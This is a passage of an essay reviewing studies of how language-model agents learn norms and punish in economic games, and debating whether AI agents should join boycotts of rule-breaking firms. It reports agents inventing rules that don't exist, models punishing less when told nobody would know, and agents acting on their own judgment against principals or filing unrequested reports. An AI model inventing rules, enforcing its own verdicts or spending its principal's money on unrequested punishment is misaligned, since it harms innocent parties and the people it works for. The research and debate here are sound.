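Li and colleagues also tested the effect of unenforced habits, with a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all its neighbours an extra habit, either using the same exit or pausing after every move. Nobody punished agents who didn't share the habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms and did worse on the two that forbade a particular door.

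GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than Gemma-3 4B, but this may not fully explain the difference, since in the debates the best norm-followers copied the most. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, while joint success in NormGym counts only violations and unfinished tasks, so a newcomer that needlessly paused after every move could still finish in time with a perfect score. Li and colleagues also checked the written guesses and report that the model never mistook the habit for the norm. But their appendix shows that when the bottom door was forbidden, the model took its neighbours' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. The eight norms were also the ones the model found easiest.

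The sanctions also differ. A red X in NormGym follows a single move, so the newcomer can stop pausing and see at once that no red X appears. "No response." applies to a whole message of perhaps several hundred words, any of which could be the problem. Ordinary sanctions, such as a lost contract, often come without an explanation too.

Despite GPT-5.6 Sol's result, strong models can infer rules that don't exist. Even without planted habits, 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final guesses had no basis in the actual norm, and another 29% only restated the model's instructions. For one norm, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left but invented an exit route and several forbidden areas. An agent that obeyed such a list would waste some effort avoiding harmless acts, but one that enforced it would punish people who had followed the norm.

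### What the tests leave out

Both tests make learning a norm easier than usual because a single newcomer joins a community that already follows the norm, the norm never changes, and the neighbours do not adapt to the newcomer. NormGym also punishes every violation immediately and in public, so the newcomer has to learn only what the community forbids (*C*), not how likely anyone is to respond (*σ*). Among people, the likelihood of a response is often harder to learn, as the simulations with silly rules illustrate. The penalty for a violation in NormGym always equals the reward for the whole task, so an agent never gains by breaking the norm. The benchmark therefore can't identify an agent that understands a rule but breaks it whenever nobody is looking.

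The newcomer cannot punish anyone in either test. In NormGym it can move or wait, and in the debates it can only send messages about the question. The simulation imposes the red X, so no neighbour has to decide whether punishing is worth the effort.

The closest evidence on judging others comes from the fine-tuning experiment, which tested whether Qwen3-VL-4B could tell if another agent's move broke an unfamiliar norm. Half the moves in the test were violations. The model was right 53.4% of the time before training, barely better than guessing, and 79.9% of the time after. In a real community, most acts are innocent. Suppose that 50 acts in 1,000 break the norm, and that the model is equally accurate on violations and innocent acts. It would then flag about 40 violations and 190 innocent acts, so more than four in five of its accusations would be wrong. A stronger model would probably judge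 better, but Li and colleagues ran this test only on the small one.

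## How language models punish when given the chance

Some experiments, unlike NormGym, let language models punish, either as the observer in a dictator game or as group members in a public goods game. The results conflict. As observers, most models punish more readily than people do. In public goods games, some models never punish, and others punish high contributors more than low ones.

### Punishing a one-point difference

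*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people over 796,100 decisions. In its game, two players earn 30 points together and one of them proposes a split, ranging from 15:15 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points can keep them all or give up a randomly set number of them, from 0 to 9, to cut the proposer's earnings to zero. Because the penalty never varies, the game measures whether an observer punishes but not how harshly. The agents ran on four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received a description of a human participant to play.

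All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of doing it divided by the chance of not doing it) were 11.7 times the human odds for o3-mini and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person would punish a given split at a given price 25% of the time, those ratios imply about 80% for o3-mini and 94% for R1. People punished more often as the split became more uneven, while the models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed about level up to 20:10. The price of punishing also affected the models' choices less than people's.

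The four models are now old. This version of GPT-3.5 dates from January 2024, and the newest, an update of DeepSeek-R1, from May 2025. O3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and their responses to the price were closer to people's than those of the other two. Liu and colleagues see a development like that of children, who start with all-or-nothing judgements and later learn to weigh costs, but four models are too few to establish such a trend.

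*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 54 people on much the same 60-decision game. DeepSeek-V3 again punished uneven splits almost regardless of the cost, but Qwen-2.5, a small open model, rarely punished at all. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to people, although they punished very uneven splits more often than people did. The two studies share two researchers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

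### What a reported emotion shows

The participants in *Outraged AI* also rated their emotions after seeing each split and again after deciding, on scales from −100 to 100. The models mostly reported stronger displeasure at uneven splits than people did, and agents that reported more displeasure punished more often. To test whether giving the ratings mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the game without them.

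Asking for the rating roughly doubled the odds that a person would punish, and did about the same for o3-mini. It raised the odds more than fivefold for DeepSeek-R1 and more than tenfold for DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-3.5 changed the most. The comparison with people is rough because it rests on 76 participants who saw much harsher splits than the models did, with the recipient getting 10% to 23% of the money.

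Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that what a model writes about emotion can change what it does next. They conclude that the models' decisions may arise from an intermediate emotional state and not from a fixed rule. But a language model continues from the text it has already produced. After it has written "−60" about a split, punishing is the consistent way to go on, whether or not anything like a feeling lies behind the number. They also believe their design rules out the possibility that the models merely picked up the link between emotion and punishment from human writing. I don't think it does, since a model trained on many stories of angry people who punish would behave the same way.

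The differences between the models are also evidence against the simple view that emotion drives punishment. The correlation between how pleasant the reported emotion was and how often the agent punished was strongest in o3-mini (−0.73), yet asking for the report changed its behaviour no more than it changed people's. The correlation was weak in GPT-3.5 (−0.10), yet asking changed its behaviour the most, so being asked seems to have affected GPT-3.5 more than the emotion it reported. To check whether the request alone could increase punishment, Liu and colleagues had some people solve a sum instead of rating their emotions. This did not increase punishment, but they report no such check for the models.

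Liu and colleagues propose looking inside the models for activity related to emotion, which would be better evidence. A company that asks its agent how it feels about a violation should expect the agent to punish more, at least if it resembles these models.

### Reasoning models that hold back

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether models that reason before answering are less willing to spend points on a stranger's behalf. They compared ordinary models from four companies with reasoning versions from the same companies. The table shows how often, in 100 one-shot games, a model spent points to punish someone who had mistreated another player or the model itself.

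| Model | Punished on another player's behalf | Punished on its own behalf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 13 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 79 |

Reasoning made the models from all four companies less cooperative, but it had no consistent effect on third-party punishment. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less on others' behalf than their ordinary models did. DeepSeek's punished slightly more, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on. o1's figure of 59 is low compared with the other models, but it roughly matches the share of observers who punished in Zurich.

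The models also reverse the pattern in Zurich, where victims punished more than bystanders did. None of the models in the table punished more often on its own behalf than on another's, and GPT-4o hardly ever punished on its own behalf. This may be because developers train chat models not to press their own interests, but Li and Shirado did not test this.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could reward as well as punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave the target one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. People in the original experiment punished 1.66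 times for every reward they gave. The models' ratio ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting, though the o3-mini figure comes from a single run.

These ratios don't prove that the models were unwilling to punish. No GPT-4o agent contributed five tokens or fewer, so there was no blatant free rider to punish. Groups of Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens out of 20 on average, slightly more than the human groups. O1-mini's results are more informative, because 69% of its contributions were five tokens or fewer. It joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time, so it mostly avoided both cooperation and enforcement.

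Rewards would have been a weak defence against a determined free rider. In a full group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment. With rewards, they would have to ensure that each contributor received about 16 tokens more than the free rider, and do so in every round, even when nobody was tempted.

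### When contributors get punished

Language models can also punish the wrong members of a group. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four play a ten-round public goods game, using six sizes of the open model family Qwen 2.5. The chance to punish raised final-round contributions among people by about 12 tokens out of 20, but slightly lowered contributions among the models at every size.

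| Size (billions of parameters) | Change in final contribution when agents could punish | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

At three of the six model sizes, members who contributed more received clearly more punishment. Two sizes showed almost no pattern, and the largest model leaned towards punishing low contributors, as people in Boston and Copenhagen did.

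Revenge drives some antisocial punishment among people, but Teo found no sign of it among the agents. Those punished in one round were about as likely as others to punish in the next. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo calls the finding unstable because it changed with the model's size and the word used for the sanction. The software that read the agents' replies counted any reply it couldn't interpret as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

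*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a wider range of open models in the same kind of game. The chance to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by more than half of what each player could contribute. Contributions fell more in models that spent more on punishment, and did not change in two that never punished, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The median model spent 2.5 points per agent per round on punishment. Each point spent removed three from the punished player, so the group lost 10 points per agent per round, while full cooperation earns each player only 12 points more than no cooperation.

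Punishment had less room to raise contributions in these games than in games among people, whose contributions usually fall without it. In Bin Tareaf's games without punishment, contributions rose in seven of 11 models and fell in only one. Gemma 2, for instance, was contributing 99% of its points by the last round, so punishment could hardly have raised its contributions. Teo's models contributed between 8 and 16 tokens out of 20 without punishment, which left more room for improvement, but punishment did not raise their contributions either.

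### Punishing for an audience

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate Jordan and colleagues' experiment on whether punishers look trustworthy. One agent saw a player keep $10 it could have shared, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A Chooser then decided how much money to send the agent.

Without personas, every agent punished. Cross and colleagues then gave each agent a background and personality, and had it consider what kind of person its partner was. After that, 64.8% of agents punished when the Chooser would learn of it, and 48.9% did when the instructions said the decision would stay private. Choosers sent punishers 50% of their money and non-punishers 41%, compared with 62% and 45% in the human experiment. Punishers also returned more of the money than non-punishers did, as in the human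 experiment.

Part of this result may come from the personas. Each agent had to describe its approach to trust and fairness as opposed to maximising its own payoff, and this description was included in the prompt for its later decisions. An agent that has described itself as fair is likely both to punish a selfish player and to return money. The simulation can't show that punishing reveals a hidden trait, because the trait was already in the prompt.

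Cross and colleagues interpret the drop in punishment in private as the share that people do for reputation, and the remaining 48.9% as evidence of intrinsic moral motives. Both are predictions about people, and they propose testing them on people. In this study they measured GPT-4o playing personas, and it punished less when the instructions said that nobody would find out.

The researchers also simulated an experiment in which gossip had been more effective among people when they could vote someone out of a round. The agents reproduced this result only after the researchers asked them about the best strategy for long-term earnings. When the researchers asked about the agents' feelings instead, groups with the vote contributed less than groups that could only gossip.

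### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from prompts. Of the four models in *Outraged AI*, GPT-3.5 behaved least like people, yet it was among the most humanlike in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which used nearly the same game but different personas. Bin Tareaf found that changing prompt details that ought not to matter had large effects on cooperation. Listing the two possible moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 points.

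Teo kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the name of the sanction. The name affected contributions, though the harsher word did not consistently lower them. Groups of the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the instructions called the sanction "punishment" and 5.9 when they called it "points". One prompt therefore isn't enough to establish how a model punishes, and the table from Teo's study shows that one model size isn't either.

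Models may also have seen these games in their training data. The dictator game with an observer has been famous since 2004, and a model trained on text about it will have learned that people punish unfair splits. Bin Tareaf tested for this kind of recall in the ultimatum game by giving the recipient 40 points for rejecting any offer, so a recipient trying to maximise points should reject everything below 40. Only one of 12 models, the one trained to reason, used that threshold. Qwen3-32B's threshold was about a third of the total, where people tend to set it in the ordinary game, so it accepted 33 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

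It would be useful to change the observer's game in a similar way, so that one player does most of the work. An uneven division could then be fair, and a model that still punished a 16:14 split would probably be applying a remembered rule.

None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. The evidence on third-party punishment comes from models of mid-2025 or earlier, and the two studies from 2026 cover only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best models at learning norms in NormGym, may punish differently. The games also lasted 15 rounds or fewer. In the experiment by Sparks and colleagues, the difference between fines and disapproval took longer than that to emerge fully, so these games could easily miss how punishment among agents changes over months.

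### Aim, proportion and cost

Choosing whom to punish is easy in the observer's game, because only one player can have done wrong. It is harder in a group of four, where an agent has to compare contributions to identify the free rider. Several of the smaller models failed at this. The largest Qwen 2.5 model did better, which suggests that more capable models may be better at punishing the right player, but one model of that size is weak evidence.

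Even models that punish the right player do not punish in proportion to the offence. In *Outraged AI*, a proposer who splits 30 points 16:14 takes one more than an even share and loses all 16 if the observer punishes. A proposer who splits them 20:10 takes five more and loses all 20. People could not choose a smaller penalty either, but they punished small differences less often, so their average penalty grew with the offence. A model that punishes both splits almost every time makes the proposer lose nearly as much for taking one extra point as for taking five.

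The models are less sensitive to the price of punishing than people are, by an amount that varies from model to model. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision from the split, the price and the reported emotions, and measured how strongly each affected the prediction. In the table, a negative number means a higher price made punishment less likely, and a positive number in the last column means stronger displeasure made it more likely.

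| | Effect of price | Effect of reported emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive, which is hard to explain unless it failed to understand the price. The other models punished less when it was more expensive, as people do, but the price affected them less. Three of the four models gave reported emotion far more weight than people did.

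Liu and colleagues suggest training models on tasks with explicit consequences and on norms that distinguish minor from serious violations. Part of the difficulty is that the points in these games are worth nothing to a model. A purchasing agent would be spending its principal's money, and if it responded to price as DeepSeek-V3 did, it might spend a great deal of that money punishing a supplier for a trivial wrong.

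## Deterrence when AI agents never punish, or all punish at once

A purchasing agent that overlooked every violation would never waste its principal's money punishing a supplier for a trivial wrong. But if most firms bought through such agents, a manufacturer that ignored a court order would keep most of its customers. For this reason, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue in the Knight paper that AI agents will need to join in third-party punishment. If they do, however, they might all refuse to deal with the same innocent firm, because many run on the same few models.

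### The argument for taking part

The argument has four premises:

1. People and firms obey laws and norms partly because others refuse to deal with those who don't. The state can't replace these refusals, since it too depends on police, judges and officials choosing to cooperate.
2. AI agents are taking over the work in which people now make these refusals. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing agents by telling them to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. An agent that passed would have to choose manufacturers, sign supply contracts, arrange shipping and perhaps hire people.
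3. No principal can list in advance every violation that ought to matter, so an agent that only follows its instructions will overlook many of them.
4. When partners that overlook violations replace partners that don't, breaking the rules becomes cheaper.

Hadfield and her co-authors conclude that agents should follow the same norm as people, who expect one another to stop dealing with violators. Such refusals also restrain governments. If a government tells employers to fire anyone who opposes decrees that the legislature never passed, the order's success depends largely on whether employers resist and whether they think other employers will approve of resisting. Agents that managed staff and did whatever officials asked would remove this restraint.

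Hadfield (2025) was less definite in *Alignment is social*, a talk given before the paper came out. She asked whether people would want agents to boycott a company that discriminates by race in hiring, and called this one of the big questions. She also distinguished aligning agents with human institutions from letting them take part in those institutions, for example as voters, jurors or judges. An agent that boycotts a firm on a human court's ruling does more than obey the rules but has no say in what they are.

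### How many partners have to care

In a hypothetical example, a firm has 20 partners and can gain 20 by breaking a rule. It loses 5 for each partner that then refuses to deal with it, and each human partner refuses with a probability of 0.3. If all 20 partners are human, the firm expects to lose 20 × 0.3 × 5 = 30, so it obeys the rule. If AI partners never refuse, each one that replaces a human lowers the expected loss by 1.5.

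| AI partners out of 20 | Expected loss from refusals | Does breaking the rule pay? | Refusal rate AI partners need to deter the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | No | None |
| 6 | 21 | No | None |
| 7 | 19.5 | Yes | Above 1.4% |
| 10 | 15 | Yes | Above 10% |
| 20 | 0 | Yes | Above 20% |

Deterrence fails once AI agents make up more than a third of the firm's partners. But the last column shows that even if every partner were an AI agent, the firm would obey as long as each agent refused slightly more than one time in five, which is less often than the people they replaced. So the argument doesn't require agents as quick to punish as the models in the dictator games.

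Deterrence could also fail sooner than the table suggests, because some people punish only when they expect others to join in. If each human partner's willingness to refuse falls in proportion to the share of AI partners, then with four AI partners out of 20, each of the 16 people refuses with a probability of 0.24. The expected loss is 19.2, and the rule no longer holds. Agents can also weaken deterrence before they become the firm's partners. If an agent that asks no questions can quickly replace a customer who leaves, the firm might lose 3 from each refusal instead of 5. It would then expect to lose only 18, even if all 20 of its existing partners were human.

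The 0.3 is the least well-supported number in the example. If people refuse less than 20% of the time, breaking the rule is already profitable when every partner is human, and AI agents have no deterrent to remove. The field evidence gives some reason to suspect this, since most bystanders in the Athens underground walked past the person littering. Businesses may refuse more often, because dropping a supplier carries no risk of a beating and a firm that ignores court orders may not pay its next bill either. Hadfield and her co-authors support their claim with theory and with the practice of merchants who avoid known contract-breakers. Neither shows how much refusals deter in a modern economy, so nobody knows how much AI agents would weaken that deterrence.

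### When every agent makes the same mistake

In a second invented example, a firm has done nothing wrong, but each of its ten AI partners has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. Any partner that does so stops dealing with the firm.

| | Ten agents that err independently | Ten agents that run the same model on the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of partners lost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
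| Chance of losing at least one partner | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all ten | About one in ten trillion | 5% |

The firm loses half a partner on average in both cases. With independent errors, it will often lose one partner and almost never more than two. With a shared model, 19 innocent firms in 20 lose no partners, and the other loses all ten at once. Few firms could survive that, though many could survive losing one partner in ten.

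Real agents will fall somewhere between the two columns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a résumé-rating task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when their companies and designs differed, so replacing weak models with better ones may make agents' mistakes more alike. A firm may not know that its partners' agents are similar. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong.

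The pattern also appears in answers to legal questions, which are closer to the judgements that agents would have to make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a retailer's agent reached a wrong verdict, checking it against several other models would therefore often confirm the mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports similar signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but the overlap rests on only 12 questions and isn't statistically significant.

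These are exam questions with fixed answers. Agents judging a supplier would rely partly on their own principals' dealings with it, so their verdicts would differ. Their verdicts would be most alike when all of them had read the same accusation on social media.

Hiring offers some evidence from real decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by software from one company, pymetrics. Most employers had their own version, but all the versions scored applicants on much the same online games. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the software rejected 4% from all ten. It rejected about 42% of applications on average, and at that rate ten independent decisions would reject only about one person in 6,000 from all ten jobs, although the real positions differed in selectivity. In an earlier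 study, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that did not share a single screening system. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce.

Different versions of the software still often gave different results. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 versions, and every applicant passed at least 52. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated hiring with language models. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been 75% if all the firms had used one model, and about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

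### Why a shared verdict can be worse than a shared ranking

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that these fears are exaggerated, at least for hiring. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even with one algorithm, once the first firm hires its top candidate, its second choice becomes the next firm's top choice, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all.

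They accept that the argument changes when firms hire anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. A person then has a better chance of finding work if the firms use different algorithms. Refusing to deal with a violator is much closer to applying a threshold than to ranking candidates. Each agent decides whether a firm did wrong, and the last agent to decide won't necessarily deal with the firm just because the others refused. The customers can all buy from its competitors instead.

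If most of a firm's partners use agents that run on one publicly available model, the firm's managers can also exploit it by describing a planned violation and seeing whether it objects. Violations that the model overlooks would then go undeterred. Hedden and Raghavan consider the worry that a single algorithm is easier to game, but find that considerations of this kind count both for and against using one.

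Deterrence can depend on agreement, though. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a boycott works only because both buyers accept the same judgment of what the seller did. A court can also be wrong, and everyone who follows its ruling will then shun an innocent firm, but the firm can argue its case before the ruling and appeal afterwards. When ten copies of a model each reach the same verdict in private, the firm sees ten separate customers leave and may never learn that they all acted on one mistake. If agents boycotted firms only on the basis of a public ruling, the firm would at least know what to contest.

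Wrongful refusals also weaken deterrence. In the example with 20 partners, suppose all of them are AI agents that refuse violators 30% of the time and innocent firms 5% of the time. A firm that breaks the rule expects to lose 30, but a firm that obeys it still expects to lose 5. Breaking the rule therefore adds 25 to a firm's expected loss, which still exceeds the gain of 20. If agents wrongly refused innocent firms more than 10% of the time, breaking the rule would be more profitable than obeying it.

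### Whether the law could do the work

One reply to the argument for participation is that the state could make up for the lost refusals. In the example, if half the partners were AI agents that never refused, the firm would expect to lose 15. A 10% chance of a fine of 100 would raise that to 25 and restore deterrence. If all the partners were AI agents, the chance of a fine would have to be slightly more than 20%. In a country with effective bailiffs, the haulage company doesn't need a retailer's help when the manufacturer ignores the court, because bailiffs can seize the manufacturer's trucks.

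Hadfield and her colleagues answer that litigation is slow, expensive and uncertain, and that it fails when officials won't or can't uphold the law. This answer is strong for disputes across borders, sums too small to sue over, and governments that break their own rules, but weaker for ordinary breaches of contract where courts work well. The law also offers no remedy for violations of norms that aren't written into it.

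Governments can combine the two approaches. They already require banks to refuse services to people engaged in crime and to companies that haven't registered properly. A legislature could similarly require AI agents to avoid suppliers that defy valid court orders. Agents would then avoid these suppliers because the law required it, and no developer or retailer would have to decide which wrongs deserve a boycott.

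### Whom the agent works for

The companies that build agents mostly want them to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. An agent that dropped a cheap supplier on its own initiative would be spending its principal's money on a cause the principal may not share.

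OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". The company presumably wasn't thinking of a boycott of a firm that defies the courts. But if thousands of agents running on one model shut out an innocent firm, that would be exclusion on a large scale, regardless of intent.

An agent's loyalty conflicts less with joining a boycott if its principal makes the decision. The retailer can tell its agent to avoid suppliers that ignore court orders, and an agent that obeys is both loyal and a third-party punisher. However, every principal would prefer other firms' agents to bear the expense, which is the second-order free rider problem again. Retailers that wanted the benefit of a boycott could commit to it together through a trade association, as the Knight paper suggests for resisting political pressure.

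The conflict is sharpest when the principal has broken the norm. In one of the paper's scenarios, a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and demands payment before it delivers again. If the supplier needs the retailer's business too much to stop delivering, an agent that only minimises the retailer's costs will ignore the judgment and keep ordering. Hadfield and her co-authors note that a reputation for ignoring court orders could drive away other partners, so paying may be in the retailer's interest. But that holds only if the other partners' agents care about court orders, which is itself in doubt.

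### Boycotts that go too far

A private boycott can itself be illegal. In the United States, competitors who agree to cut off a firm may violate antitrust law. Retailers who commit their agents to a joint boycott would have to consider that risk, and ten retailers whose agents merely run on the same model might have to explain why they all made the same decision.

Boycotts can also become a political weapon. Hadfield and her co-authors don't want agents to pressure business partners over their support for a political party, or to enforce partisan norms that lack broader consensus or a basis in legal rights. Another of their scenarios shows how hard it is to draw that line. A salesperson for a new supplier sends emails that disparage either a racial group or a political party. One community might want agents to ignore the political remarks but hold the racial ones against the supplier, as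 a sign that the salesperson doesn't respect anti-discrimination law. Another might regard a salesperson's opinions as irrelevant to business. A third might reject any supplier whose staff attack people in commercial correspondence.

The evidence can be as contested as the norm. In a further scenario, many people on social media accuse a long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes. In one variation, a lower court has found the supplier guilty, and in another, the supplier has only expressed political support for not paying. An agent that treated all three alike would punish a rumour and an opinion as severely as an offence. The paper leaves such questions to each community's classification institutions. This is consistent with its theory, but it means the case for agents taking part depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

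### Leaving the decision to people

An agent could report a supplier's conduct to its principal and let a person decide whether to drop the supplier. Hadfield and her co-authors describe a retailer with perhaps thousands of suppliers, where constant supervision would be expensive. But people would need to review only the doubtful cases. If a retailer had 2,000 suppliers and its agent flagged 1% of them each month, people would make 20 decisions a month.

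This arrangement might strengthen deterrence. Suppose that human partners notice half of all violations and act on 60% of those, so they refuse 30% of the time. An agent that noticed 90% of violations and reported them to people who still acted on 60% would raise the refusal rate to 54%. If every partner used such an agent, people would need to act on only about 22% of the reports to keep the firm in the first example honest. People could also use knowledge that the model lacks, which would make ten partners less likely to all make the same error.

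The benefit depends on people actually making the decisions. A manager who approves every recommendation only adds a delay, and the experiment on judicial decisions suggests that the public might accept the result anyway. People might also find it easier to drop a supplier when a machine has already recommended it.

### Online outrage as a precedent

The internet has already made one form of punishment almost effortless for millions of people. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) reviews what happened when people brought habits formed in small groups to the internet. As the number of possible punishers grows, each punishes only slightly less, so the total punishment keeps growing. An offender who would once have faced a few angry neighbours may now face thousands of strangers, none of whom decided how much punishment the offender should receive in total.

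The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose 1,000 agents read about a violation that gained a firm 20, and each has a 0.3 probability of posting a bad review that costs the firm 1. The firm expects to lose 300, which is 15 times its gain, even though each agent's response is mild and defensible. In an Enga village court, by contrast, the magistrates set a single total.

Heavier punishment may also deter less. According to Robertson and colleagues, onlookers who see a crowd shaming one person tend to see the crowd as bullies and sympathise with the offender. Offenders may resent the punishment instead of regretting the act, and they can easily leave one online group and join another. With commercial agents, a firm could not escape this way if registries tied its record to its identity. The penalty would then deter real offences better, but a mistaken verdict would also be a worse injustice.

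The evidence about the internet is less settled than the comparison suggests. The review acknowledges that most studies of social media are correlational. It also cites a dissenting view from Bor and Petersen, that people are about as hostile offline as online and the internet only makes hostile people more visible. Online publicity has also helped victims whom newspapers ignored and helped protesters organise.

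Agents needn't post for attention or keep going because others are angry, as people in an online crowd might. An operator could have its agents check how many others had already refused to deal with a firm, and stop once the combined penalty fit the offence. That would require agents from different companies to share records of their sanctions and agree on what the offence deserved.

### Rules as instruments of domination

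So far we have assumed that enforcing a community's rules is good for its members if the enforcers get the facts right. Wylie and Gantman (2024) dispute this in *Cooperation, domination* for codified rules, which are written rules with set penalties that an institution enforces. They argue that such rules support cooperation but also let powerful groups control weaker ones, and that neither function ranks above the other. Their historical examples include the Virginia Slave Codes of 1705, which protected slavery by law.

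Their explanation is that written rules make enforcement easier. Telling a stranger to pick up after his dog is awkward, but less so if the law is on your side. In New York, someone who sees a person spraying graffiti can call a municipal complaints line and leave the rest to the police. The caller needs no justification beyond the rule, doesn't confront anyone and never has to see the penalty. When enforcement is this easy, people can use it for any motive. Many written rules are broken all the time and rarely enforced, and people can invoke them against somebody they dislike for other reasons. In one study that Wylie and Gantman cite, people who favoured social hierarchy were more likely to want the police to intervene over a rarely enforced offence, such as illegal parking, when the offender was Black than when the offender was white.

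An AI agent makes enforcement even easier, since it can search thousands of suppliers' records for breaches of rules that nobody remembers. A retailer that wanted to drop a supplier for a bad reason could have its agent search only that supplier's record, and the agent would almost certainly find a breach.

The obvious reply is that an agent could check every supplier against the same rules, which a prejudiced caller would never do. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when all decisions come from one algorithm than when they emerge from many. The pymetrics data partly support them. The company tried to remove bias from its models, and its overall figures showed no racial gap large enough to trigger scrutiny under American employment guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found such a gap against Black applicants in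 10.6% of positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied for at least one of those positions. One company's records made the discovery possible, but only once independent researchers could see them.

Consistent enforcement doesn't help when the rule is unjust, and human enforcers have sometimes softened such rules by ignoring violations. An audience member raised a version of this objection after Hadfield's 2025 talk, arguing that institutions stay tied to human interests partly because they need people to carry out their decisions. Agents would remove that dependence, the questioner said, and concentrate power in whoever controlled them. Hadfield replied that she wants agents to align with human institutions, and proposed bringing juries of ordinary people into the process. She also granted that the danger is real, citing the influence that corporations, another kind of artificial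 entity, have already gained over politics.

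## False and unrequested reports by AI agents, and who answers for them

An agent that thinks a supplier has cheated can report it to a marketplace, a regulator or a newspaper and leave the punishment to them, instead of boycotting the supplier itself. Reporting takes a single message, and if a marketplace responds by closing the supplier's account, the supplier loses every customer there.

When reporting takes little effort, people who leave it to others save almost nothing, so the second-order free rider problem nearly disappears. But false reports take just as little effort. If four sellers share 120 customers equally and one gets a rival expelled with a false report, the remaining three have 40 customers each instead of 30. Communities that rely on reports therefore need to check them, as Turkana age-mates do before they punish a man for cowardice.

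### Reports against competitors

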